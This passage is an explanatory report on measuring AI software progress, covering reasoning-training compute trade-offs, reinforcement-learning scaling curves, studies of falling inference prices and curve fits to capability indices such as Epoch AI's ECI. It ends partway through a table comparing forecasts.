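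Those extra tokens can eventually use more compute than was saved in training. Suppose a reasoning model with 100 billion parameters, trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, performs as well as a conventional model trained with 10²⁶. If parameters and data grew equally, the conventional model has about 3.2 times as many parameters. If it answers in 1,000 tokens and the reasoning model in 15,000, each answer from the reasoning model takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ more FLOP. This extra compute cancels the training saving after about 38 billion answers, which a popular service could reach within a year. The saving still counts as a training gain by the definition used here, but it comes partly from shifting compute from training to inference.

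The gain also varies by task. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks they examined, and models gained little at creative writing or at identifying where photographs were taken. Reasoning training works best when a computer can check the answers, and benchmarks contain an unusually large share of such tasks.

A single tenfold gain is large in the year it arrives but averages only about 1.5× a year over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Growth of 10× a year over those six years would multiply efficiency by a million. Multiplying the roughly 30× from the NanoGPT speedrun by 12× for data and 10× for reasoning gives only 3,600×, and any overlap would lower the total. Distillation and scale-dependent gains could explain some of the remaining factor of nearly 300, but the gap is also a reason to doubt that efficiency grew 10× a year over the whole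 period. Ho himself says progress may have sped up with the recent rise of post-training.

### How reinforcement learning scales

Reinforcement learning, the main method of reasoning training, has the model attempt problems many times and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers could expand it very quickly at first because it began as a small part of total training compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute for this stage of R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, as for pre-training. Increasing the compute for that stage tenfold would raise the total by about a third. Another tenfold increase would multiply the new total by about 3.5.

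OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, which may explain why reasoning training could produce a one-time jump followed by a short period of fast growth. The timing fits Epoch AI's *Frontier AI Capabilities Accelerated*, which finds that the pace of improvement on Epoch AI's index nearly doubled around the time reasoning models appeared. Scaling up reasoning training also helps explain how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 with less compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training for a smaller model.

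Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time studying how far such growth can go. They trained mainly a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its pass rate on problems they had held back. The pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve in reinforcement learning compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

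Many common adjustments mainly changed how quickly a model approached the ceiling, but a few raised the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, for example, raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. When the ceiling changes, the efficiency gain depends on the target pass rate, so no single number describes it. Suppose both versions start at 0.20, with the same C_mid and B = 1. The better version needs 1.8× less compute to reach a pass rate of 0.40 and 5.5× less to reach 0.50. At 0.55 the gain is infinite, because the lower-ceiling version never reaches that rate. Some methods that looked better in short runs also did worse in long ones, so choosing a method from small experiments can lead to the wrong choice.

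Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model reached a higher pass rate, and developers can also add new problems, so a ceiling for one model and one set of problems does not imply a ceiling for the field. Such a ceiling does suggest that reinforcement learning will yield smaller and smaller gains unless other parts of training improve too.

How much reasoning training can improve models depends partly on whether it teaches new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) compared models before and after training on mathematics problems. Most often, the trained model solved more problems than the original on the first attempt but fewer when both had 1,024 attempts at each problem. The original model could already solve many of these problems occasionally, and training made some successful strategies more common at the expense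 of others.

One exception was BoxNet, a task the original Qwen model rarely solved. Training raised first-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Across six benchmarks, about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 answers from the original model. A larger sample might have included those strategies, so this is weak evidence of a new ability. The training also lasted only 200 steps, compared with more than 7,000 in the longest run by Khatri and colleagues. Other researchers have reported that longer training widens the range of problems a model can solve.

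Cheng and colleagues also derived two possible scaling laws, one S-shaped and the other a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Only the S-shaped curve levels off, but the two can look alike over a short range of compute. The fitted curves predicted later progress better for some training data and types of task than for others. Khatri and colleagues' smooth predictions in mathematics may therefore not carry over to other fields.

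### What unpublished figures leave unknown

None of these experiments measures how much more efficient post-training becomes each year at the leading companies. Outsiders usually see a model's scores but not its reinforcement learning compute, so they cannot tell whether higher scores come from better methods or more compute.

Reinforcement learning uses compute to generate attempts, many of which fail, and sometimes to run other models that judge them. Khatri and colleagues measured compute in chip-hours, so keeping chips from sitting idle counted as an improvement even though it need not reduce the number of operations. To compare methods fairly, researchers would need separate figures, not just a total, for generating attempts and updating the model, along with the compute for any teacher model and the number of tokens the finished model uses per answer.

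Li and colleagues note that even developers who release their models, such as Meta and Mistral, do not release the training sets, so nobody outside the companies can repeat Patel and Han's experiment with the expert-written and synthetic data that Millidge considers so important. The main estimate Anson Ho could find for post-training was 3× a year, from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic calls the estimate informal and gives no reasoning for it.

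## Price records for a fixed level of performance

AI companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for training, but they publish what they charge for their models. These prices reflect improvements that outsiders cannot study directly, including those from post-training and private data. Estimates of how fast the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen range from less than 2× to 900× a year. The best attempt to allow for cheaper chips and thinner profit margins puts the fall due to better methods at roughly 3× a year. However, this saving is in running models, and developers can achieve part of it in ways that make training less efficient.

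### How price studies work

Many price studies apply Scher's method for training compute to prices. A researcher chooses a benchmark score, finds each model that reached it at a lower price than any earlier model, and fits a line to the logarithms of these record prices. The results are as sensitive to a few unusual models as Scher's are.

Studies also differ in whether they track the price per token or the price per completed task. A token is a unit of text, and prices are usually quoted per million tokens. The price per task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The cost of reaching that score fell about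 3×, or 5× a year. Since the number of tokens fell almost 9×, the price per token must have risen nearly 3×, so a study of token prices would have recorded an increase.

Both prices differ from the provider's own costs for chips, electricity and so on. Suppose a task costs a provider $1 to run and the customer pays $5. A year later, better methods have cut the cost to $0.33 and competition has pushed the price down to $0.42. The price has fallen 12×, but efficiency has improved only 3×.

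### Why one study found anything from 9× to 900×

The widest range comes from *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), by Ben Cottier and three co-workers at Epoch AI. They tracked the price per token of models that matched past record scores on six benchmarks of general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and human preference. They left out reasoning models, which use so many more tokens that comparing prices per token would be misleading. The median fall was 50× a year.

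Matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, the set of PhD-level science questions, became cheaper by 40× a year. These are the record prices behind that figure:

| Date | Cheapest model so far to match GPT-4 | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
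| December 2024 | Phi-4 | $0.12 |

Most of the fall happened in the six months to May 2024, including a 12-fold drop in a single week. The price hardly changed over the next seven months. The average rate also depends on how it is calculated. Using only the first and last prices gives 27× a year instead of 40×.

The fastest rate in the range is based on less data than the slowest. The 9× a year rate, for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU, is fitted to six record prices over 19 months. The 900× rate, for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, is fitted to only four record prices over seven months. The last of those four belongs to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model that cost $0.12 when the previous record was $2.19. Without Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash would set the next two records, and the fitted rate would drop to about 150× a year.

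Prices may also have fallen faster later in the period. When Cottier and co-workers dropped all data from before January 2024, the median rate rose from 50× to 200× a year. The rate increased even for levels of performance that models had reached before 2024, so newer and harder thresholds cannot fully explain the increase. But the shorter period left fewer prices to fit.

Leaving out reasoning models and using token prices probably did not cause the fast rates of price decline. In six cases the team also calculated the cost of running the whole benchmark, and the largest difference was between a decline of 400× a year in the price per token and 200× in the full cost. Tuning models to the benchmarks is a more serious concern, and Epoch AI has since described the study as "probably" unusually vulnerable to it.

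### Pricing the whole benchmark

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated a much slower fall of 5× to 10× a year. Hans Gundlach also led the retraining experiments on the LSTM and the transformer, but this work uses market data. The team recovered old token prices from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark. They then fitted one equation to all the models:

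ln(price) = β₀ + β₁·logit(score) + β₂·t

Here logit(score) is the log-odds of a correct answer and t is time in years. β₂ measures how the price changes over time at a fixed score. On GPQA Diamond it is about −1.67, so the price falls by a factor of e^1.67 ≈ 5.3 each year.

The main results use only models on the price–performance frontier, meaning those that no earlier model beat on both price and score. The team also fitted the equation to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The table shows the yearly fall in price, with 90% intervals, for GPQA Diamond, competition mathematics (AIME) and software engineering (SWE-bench Verified).

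| Models | GPQA Diamond | AIME | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 5.3× (2.4 to 11.5) | 11.7× (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7× (0.7 to 32) |
| Frontier, open-weight only | 4.6× (2.2 to 9.6) | 4.7× (1.9 to 11.3) | No estimate |
| All | 3.8× (2.1 to 6.8) | 7.0× (3.7 to 13.2) | 1.6× (0.4 to 6.9) |
| All open-weight | 1.2× (0.6 to 2.4) | 2.7× (1.4 to 5.2) | No estimate |

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why they found a slower fall in prices than Cottier's team did. They counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark, and they did not cover the first year after GPT-4, when prices may have fallen unusually quickly. The last reason is unconvincing, since Cottier's team found the fastest falls after January 2024. The number of models probably matters more, because one cheap model has less influence on a trend line through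 53 points than on one through four.

The rate still depends heavily on the level of performance. When the team grouped models by GPQA Diamond score, prices fell 31× a year in the highest group and 1.7× a year in the lowest.

### Separating chips, methods and margins

Many companies can offer the same open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in open-weight prices to cheaper hardware and better methods. They attribute the extra fall among closed models to shrinking profit margins. Epoch AI's estimate that chips deliver about 30% more performance per dollar each year supplies the hardware factor. The breakdown for models on the frontier is:

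| Benchmark | Total fall per year | Hardware | Better methods | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 1.3× | 3.5× | 1.2× |
| AIME | 11.7× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 2.5× |

The published figures for better methods are slightly lower, at 3.2× and 3.3×, because the paper treats a 30% gain in performance per dollar as a 30% cut in cost, which implies a hardware factor of 1.43× rather than 1.3×. If hardware instead improved by 1.5× a year, Epoch AI's figure for chips since 2023, better methods would account for 3.1×. The choice of hardware trend therefore makes little difference, and hardware and methods together explain a fall of 4.6× to 4.7× a year.

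The remainder is harder to interpret because it would include both thinner margins and any advantage closed developers gained from methods that open developers lacked. Margins on open models may also have shrunk, in which case better methods would account for less than 3×. The venture capital firm a16z argued in 2024 that competition among companies hosting open models had lowered profits throughout the market.

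Restricting the sample to frontier models has a larger effect. Among all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 1.2× a year, less than the hardware trend alone would predict. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many developers optimize for speed or for skills outside the benchmark. The frontier is the right sample for a customer who always buys the cheapest adequate model, but it excludes models that didn't improve on earlier ones. The rate of 3× a year therefore describes progress by only the most cost-effective developers.

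### Why the newest models cost more to run

While the price of reaching a fixed score fell, the cost of running the best available model rose. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark grew between 3× and 18× a year. If a given amount of inference becomes 10× cheaper but the next improvement needs 100× more of it, the best result costs 10× more.

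Gundlach and colleagues compared progress over time with and without a control for price to see how much of the improvement came from higher spending. Controlling for price roughly halved the measured rate of improvement of frontier models on GPQA Diamond, but reduced it by only about 15% to 20% on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have raised scores in mathematics and coding without directly raising the cost of inference.

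Customers could therefore pay much less this year for last year's performance, but those who always used the strongest model paid more.

### Faster falls for newer capabilities

A later Epoch AI study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), also counted tokens and found that costs fell faster, by 13× a year since 2023. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Costs fell 50% to 52% a quarter in mathematics (about 16× to 19× a year) and 39% to 43% a quarter in games (about 7× to 9× a year).

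The price of reaching a given score fell fastest just after a model first reached it, by an average of 66% a quarter, or about 75× a year. Two years later, the average fall was 32% a quarter, or 4.7× a year. For example, an OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025 reached a certain score on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question.

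Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing the idea, that the first company to offer a capability can charge a premium until rivals catch up. In that case, the cost of providing the capability may be falling more slowly than the price, as Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out. But the same pattern could have technical causes. The first model to reach a score is often large and inefficient, and developers can soon replace it with a smaller model trained on its answers.

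### A price index for the whole market

Customers don't always switch to the cheapest model, so a price index has to cover more than the frontier. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability score for each model, estimated from many benchmarks. He fitted an equation of the kind that statisticians use for computers and other products that improve quickly:

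ln(p) = α + β·θ + δₜ

Here p is the price per token and θ is the model's capability. The term δₜ tracks the price in month t for a model of constant capability. If average prices stay the same while the average model improves by one unit, δₜ falls by β.

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4). The entire decline came from better models, since the average posted price rose slightly. An index that tracked only the prices of existing models would have shown a fall of 7% a year. Companies usually introduce a better model at about the same price as the old one and don't change the old model's price.

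The 1.7× is far below the 5× to 10× in *The Price of Progress*, partly because it describes typical prices instead of the lowest. But even the lowest prices in Zhu's data fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.3 a year at two fixed levels of capability. Those levels were already fairly ordinary by January 2025, and prices for older capabilities tend to fall more slowly. The price per token also doesn't include any savings from shorter answers.

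The direction of the trend in price per completed task depends on the method and the months covered. Zhu estimates that the logarithm of the price rose by 0.31 a year from April 2025 onwards. A version that starts in September 2025 gives a rise of 0.79, and one that starts in March 2026 gives a fall of 0.48. The interval around each estimate includes zero. The main problem is that the token counts come from a single measurement in summer 2026, and he had to apply them to all earlier months. He withdrew the price-per-task result reported in the paper's first version and concluded that the data do not establish a decline. The data also cannot be used to test Emberson and Roodman's figure of 13×, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models on that study's cost frontier.

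Zhu considers it established that the price per token at constant capability fell faster than the prices of existing models, because this held in the central estimate under every treatment of the capability scores. He is much less sure of the size of the fall. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor his capability scale showed signs that newer models had seen the questions in training. When he removed those six, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the distances between them on the scale did. The index depends on those distances, so the estimated fall dropped from 0.89 to 0.38 a year in the version that takes the capability scores at face value.

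### Cheaper inference from longer training

Developers can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one on more data than would be best for training efficiency alone. This is called overtraining. Hoffmann's scaling law, which underlies Chinchilla scaling, shows what it costs. With 10²⁴ FLOP, the best choice under that formula is a model with about 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens. Smaller models can reach the same loss with these increases:

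| Model size | Training data | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.4× | 1.2× |
| One third | 5.3× | 1.8× |
| One fifth | 26× | 5.3× |
| One seventh | 200× | 28× |

Shrinking a model slightly while keeping the same performance takes little extra data, but the amount needed soon rises steeply. A model one tenth the size would need several hundred thousand times as much data, which is infeasible.

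A developer that chooses the model one third the size uses an extra 8 × 10²³ FLOP in training and saves about 5.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP on every token it later generates. The savings exceed the extra training compute after about 14 trillion tokens, or 14 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each, so the smaller model is an easy choice if it will be popular. The cost per token falls by two thirds, but reaching the same capability takes 1.8 times as much training compute, so efficiency gets worse under the definition of software progress used here.

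Distillation similarly trades more training compute for less inference compute, because someone must first train the teacher model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that using overtraining and distillation to cut inference compute tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. It lists this trade, along with hardware and pricing, among the reasons raw prices have fallen much faster than the 3× a year from better methods.

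The same paper describes as encouraging that this 3× is close to the rate that statistical fits give for pre-training. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for hardware and competition but not for overtraining, and they deliberately counted distillation as a better method. A threefold fall in inference cost could accompany a ninefold fall in training compute if better methods shrank both the model and its data threefold, or a rise in training compute if overtraining produced the whole saving.

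### Whether high inference costs will last

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the move to reasoning models has made AI progress more expensive in a lasting way. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but someone has to pay for inference each time the model runs. He thinks reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer answers, so customers get the gains only if they pay for those answers.

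Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. He bases this on a chart that OpenAI published with o1. On a mathematics test, 100× more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100× more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Since the gain from reinforcement learning was about half as large, he calculated that it would need to grow 10,000× to match the effect of 100× more inference.

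In its response, Epoch AI accepts that harder tasks often need longer answers but disputes that they will stay expensive. If the first AI system to complete a task costs $50,000 to run, a tenfold fall each year would bring this down to $500 in two years. Ord compared only models that were the best available at release, so his comparison could not show how cheap each capability became later. Epoch AI also considers the evidence on reinforcement learning thin. OpenAI's chart has no numbers on the compute axis, and other experiments show that a better training method can more than double the slope.

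Bills can also rise because models are used for larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from spending more on the same task. A model that uses 40 times as much compute for a week of work as for an hour of work has not become less efficient, and a person would also cost 40 times as much for the week.

Much of the disagreement between Epoch AI and Ord comes from their looking at different customers. In the price data, the price of any fixed capability has fallen, as Epoch AI argues, but the cost of the newest capability has been rising, as Ord argues. The fall in price at a fixed capability may slow. Epoch AI acknowledges that very small models may never manage complex, open-ended work, and that heavily distilled models seem less reliable than their benchmark scores suggest. In May 2026 Epoch AI predicted that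 a shortage of computing capacity would make the most capable models more expensive to use, even as smaller models kept improving.

### What prices can show about the shape of growth

Cottier and colleagues fitted an exponential decline because it described their data much better than a linear decline in dollars. They did not compare it with curves that bend on a logarithmic scale, so their fit cannot show that prices fell by the same factor every year.

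Other results point in opposite directions. Prices fell faster after January 2024, which looks like acceleration, but Emberson and Roodman found that the price of each capability falls more slowly as it ages. Both can be true. If the price of a new capability always falls by 75× in its first year and 5× in its third, a benchmark with many recent record scores will show a faster average fall than an older benchmark, even if efficiency improves at a steady rate.

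Prices also move in steps. February and September 2025 account for half of the fall in Zhu's index, and both falls came from newly listed models, such as DeepSeek-R1 in February and GPT-5 nano in September. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor* reports that in Emberson and Roodman's data some costs fell steadily while others stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Efficiency could still be improving smoothly. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case of a developer changing a closed model's token price after release, so even a smooth fall in costs would reach customers in jumps.

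Changes in profit margins add to the problem, especially over short periods. If competition cuts prices to a quarter of their former level relative to cost, this multiplies the yearly rate of price decline by 4 if it happens within one year, but by only 1.6 if it is spread over three years. Margins cannot shrink forever, so a rate that includes such a change will overstate future progress.

For the same reason, a pause in price declines is not good evidence that efficiency has stopped improving. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026. Progress in methods may have slowed, but providers may also have kept the savings as profit or paid more for scarce chips.

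## Curve fits to capability indices over time

Capability indices are better than prices for showing whether progress is speeding up, because they put several years of models on one scale. Researchers can test whether a straight line, a line that changes slope once or a curve best fits the scores over time. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen about twice as fast since some point in 2024 as it did before, and the newer rate has been steady. A single change of slope fits these scores at least as well as continuing acceleration does, but a few years of data are too little to distinguish the two with much confidence.

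### Four measures and eight curves

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, from April 2026, Epoch AI compared growth curves on four measures of capability:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- the 50% time horizon, which the nonprofit METR estimates mostly from software tasks
- a mathematics index built from MATH Level 5, the FrontierMath problems, a practice version of the AIME competition and results from the MathArena website
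- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

The mathematics and WeirdML indices use the same S-shaped curve as the ECI but apply it to single questions instead of whole benchmarks. For WeirdML, the researchers first adjusted the scores for lucky guesses and for questions on which no model can get full marks. For example, if guessing would give 25% and the highest achievable score is 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes (60 − 25)/(95 − 25), or 50%.

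They then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the index score or the logarithm of the time horizon, and t is the number of years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | y = a₁ + b₁t for non-reasoning models, y = a₂ + b₂t for reasoning models | One jump and one change of slope |
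| Piecewise linear | One line, or two lines with a breakpoint between them | At most one change of slope |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Tends to rise by the same percentage each year |
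| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

If the capability index is linear in the logarithm of effective compute, a straight-line fit over time means that effective compute grows exponentially. The reasoning split and the piecewise line describe step-like growth, and the other five curves describe super-exponential growth.

### Testing each curve on later models

A flexible curve can fit past scores more closely than a straight line and still predict future scores poorly. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted the scores of models left out of the fit. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's error in predicting scores over the next six months. It then added the next model to the data, refitted every curve and measured the errors again, repeating this until the data ran out. Statisticians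 call this expanding-window validation.

The team measured error as the root mean square of the misses. If a curve misses three models by 1, 2 and 3 points, its error is √((1 + 4 + 9)/3), or about 2.2 points. This is slightly more than the average miss of 2 points because squaring gives large misses extra weight. The team chose six months as the main test period in advance, and also calculated errors for the next release alone and for periods of 3, 9 and 12 months. A longer period would be a harder test of forecasting ability but would leave fewer forecasts to check.

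The team repeated the whole analysis on four versions of the data and reached the same broad conclusions with each. One version kept only models that set a record on release, and another kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into a daily series, one by carrying the best score forward until the next record and the other by interpolating between records. Interpolating prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

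To check whether the winning curve stayed first, the researchers ranked the curves again after removing one observation, or a tenth of the days, at a time. They counted a curve among the best performers if it ranked above the winner in at least 5% of these trials. With 20 models, one trial is enough. The best performers therefore include every curve that could plausibly rank first, but the researchers caution that this is not a formal statistical test.

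### Faster progress on three of the four measures

There is strong evidence that the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all rose faster than a single straight line from 2023 would predict. Across the three, the best predictions came from the reasoning split, in which reasoning models started at a higher level than the best earlier models and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. But on any one measure, several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the exact growth rate.

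The agreement between the three measures is less impressive because they track many of the same models, and the mathematics index shares MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and the practice AIME with the ECI. The reasoning split also relies on hindsight. Nobody in early 2024 would have thought to fit a separate line to reasoning models, whereas the break in the piecewise line has to be found from the scores alone. The split's strong result shows that the label is useful for describing the record, but it is weaker evidence that a forecaster could have predicted the change.

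The "reasoning model" label also covers several changes that happened within a few months of each other. Developers began to use more reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning and spent more compute on each answer. In a later update, Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as a reasoning model, and only seven released before then. The label therefore largely divides models by date, and any other change in the industry around the end of 2024 would have the same effect on the fit.

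### Why the choice of domain matters

On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Models in this test have only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions, which would explain why progress did not speed up. The result could also be due to a lack of data. Only about a year of WeirdML scores comes from before reasoning models, so a change in slope would have to be large to be detectable.

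The three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, the fields that suit reasoning training best. Progress in writing, negotiation or research planning could have continued at the old rate without much effect on these measures. Using their slopes to estimate general software progress therefore requires assuming that other fields sped up too.

The frontier can look quite different even between mathematics and programming. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Barry and Lee (2026) give OpenAI's model 166 on the general index, 170 on the mathematics version and 164 on the software engineering version. At the general index's current rate of growth, the six-point gap between mathematics and software engineering equals about five months of progress. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores lower on the general index, at 164, but leads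 in software engineering with 167.

New benchmarks for professional work show similar results. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, came first overall but did badly at software engineering. A high index score also doesn't mean that a model can do a job. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

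### The break in 2024

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had already reported that the best scores began rising 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, going from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year. The paper fitted two connected lines to the scores and used the data to determine where the lines should meet.

The team tested the method on artificial data for which it knew the right answer. In a typical simulation, 600 models appear over ten years and improve at a steady rate until a chosen date, when the rate doubles. Thirty benchmarks become harder at a constant rate. Each model is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, with random error in its scores. The team discards scores close to 0% or 100%, estimates capability from the rest, fits two lines and reports an acceleration if the second slope is steep enough compared with the first.

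With a realistic amount of error in the scores, the method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. Error delayed detection far more than anything else did. Raising it from half to four times the realistic level made detection take about four times as long, while the size of the speedup (2×, 4× or 8×) made little difference.

The method also raised many false alarms. When the simulated models improved at a constant rate, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If an acceleration was 50% likely beforehand, an alarm would raise that probability to only 1/(1 + 0.38), or about 72%, even if the method never missed a real one. In the real data, the acceleration was 1.95×, just short of the team's 2× threshold for a detection.

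The Rosetta Stone paper recommends using its method to flag possible accelerations for further study. The later curve comparison does some of this further study, because a spurious break would not usually improve predictions of later models. But the ECI comes from the same method and much of the same data, so the comparison partly reuses the original evidence.

### From index slopes to effective compute

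The slopes before and after the break can be converted into growth in effective compute with k, the capability gained when training compute rises by a factor of e. With k = 0.168, the average for the LLaMA families, the growth factors are:

before: e^(0.352/0.168) ≈ 8× a year

after: e^(0.689/0.168) ≈ 60× a year

The slope sits in the exponent, so doubling it roughly squares the yearly factor. If raw compute grew 5× a year throughout, software progress would have risen from about 1.6× to 12× a year. Other values of k give very different rates:

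| Value of k | Source of the value | Before the break | After the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | LLaMA 3.1 | 19× a year | 310× a year |
| 0.168 | Average of three LLaMA families | 8× a year | 60× a year |
| 0.20 | LLaMA 2 | 6× a year | 31× a year |
| 0.22 | All models, ignoring date | 5× a year | 23× a year |

All four rows assume that k stayed the same after April 2024. Reasoning training, which none of the LLaMA models had, may well have changed it, because larger base models might benefit more from reinforcement learning than smaller ones. If k had doubled to about 0.33, effective compute would have grown 8× a year both before and after the break, and the whole acceleration would be due to capability rising more for a given increase in compute. If the benefit of extra compute has been levelling off in the largest models, k would be lower and growth after the break would be even faster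 than 60× a year.

A rise in k would still be an improvement in methods, but its benefit would depend on scale, as the transformer's does, so a single yearly factor would not describe it well. The formula also counts the benefit of longer answers as growth in effective training compute.

### The rate since 2024

In the first analysis of the break on the ECI's own scale, the best score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Its data began in December 2021, and Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI's most recent update starts from GPT-4, uses data to 1 September 2026, and fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The slope is 6 points a year for ten record-setting non-reasoning models and 14 for thirteen reasoning models. The change from 15 to 14 doesn't indicate a slowdown, because the first analysis divided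 the models by date and the second by type.

Separate lines also show an initial jump. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in mid-September 2024, the reasoning line was already nearly 5 points above the line for other models, or about nine months of progress at the older rate.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 appear on both scales, so their scores can be used to convert between the two. They are 20 points apart on the ECI and 0.84 units apart in the Rosetta Stone paper, so k = 0.168 corresponds to about 4 ECI points. At that conversion, a gain of 14 points a year means effective compute grows about 33× a year, roughly half the 60× above. A fit with two connected lines cannot include a jump, so the gain from the arrival of reasoning models becomes part of a steeper slope. A fit with separate lines includes the jump as a one-time gain, which gives a lower growth rate afterwards.

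The same conversion gives only 4.5× a year for non-reasoning models, slightly less than the growth in raw compute. That would imply no software progress between 2023 and early 2025, which is hard to believe because other methods show compute requirements falling. Either k is too high for these models or the slope of 6 points a year is too low.

GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September, very close to the 165.3 that the reasoning line gives for its release date. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which Hong reports now lead the ECI. A steady trend also produces new records, so these alone don't show that progress has sped up. Extended to late November 2026, the line gives about 169, with a 90% interval of 165 to 175 for the next record. Only a score near or above 175 would suggest a faster rate.

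Other results for these models do not settle the question. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a programming benchmark where Fable 5.1 had scored 56.3%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that it also leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with 65. But a gain of 14 percentage points can be a large or small improvement in capability, depending on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. The scores up to September fit a constant rate, and there is no good evidence that the rate has risen again since.

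### One change of slope or continuing acceleration

If reasoning training raised the rate from 6 to 14 points a year in a single step, the rate should stay at 14 until something else changes. If growth is still super-exponential, the rate should keep rising, to 18 or 20. The scores so far are barely enough to distinguish between these two cases.

Consider an index that rises 7 points a year for eighteen months and then 14 points a year for another eighteen. The curve y = 3.5t + 2.33t² has the same value at the start, at the break and at the end, and is never more than 1.3 points away from the two lines in between. The 90% interval for a single recent model on the ECI is often 4 to 6 points wide, so nobody could tell from the scores which description is right. The forecasts separate only slowly:

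| Time after the last observation | Two lines | Quadratic curve | Difference |
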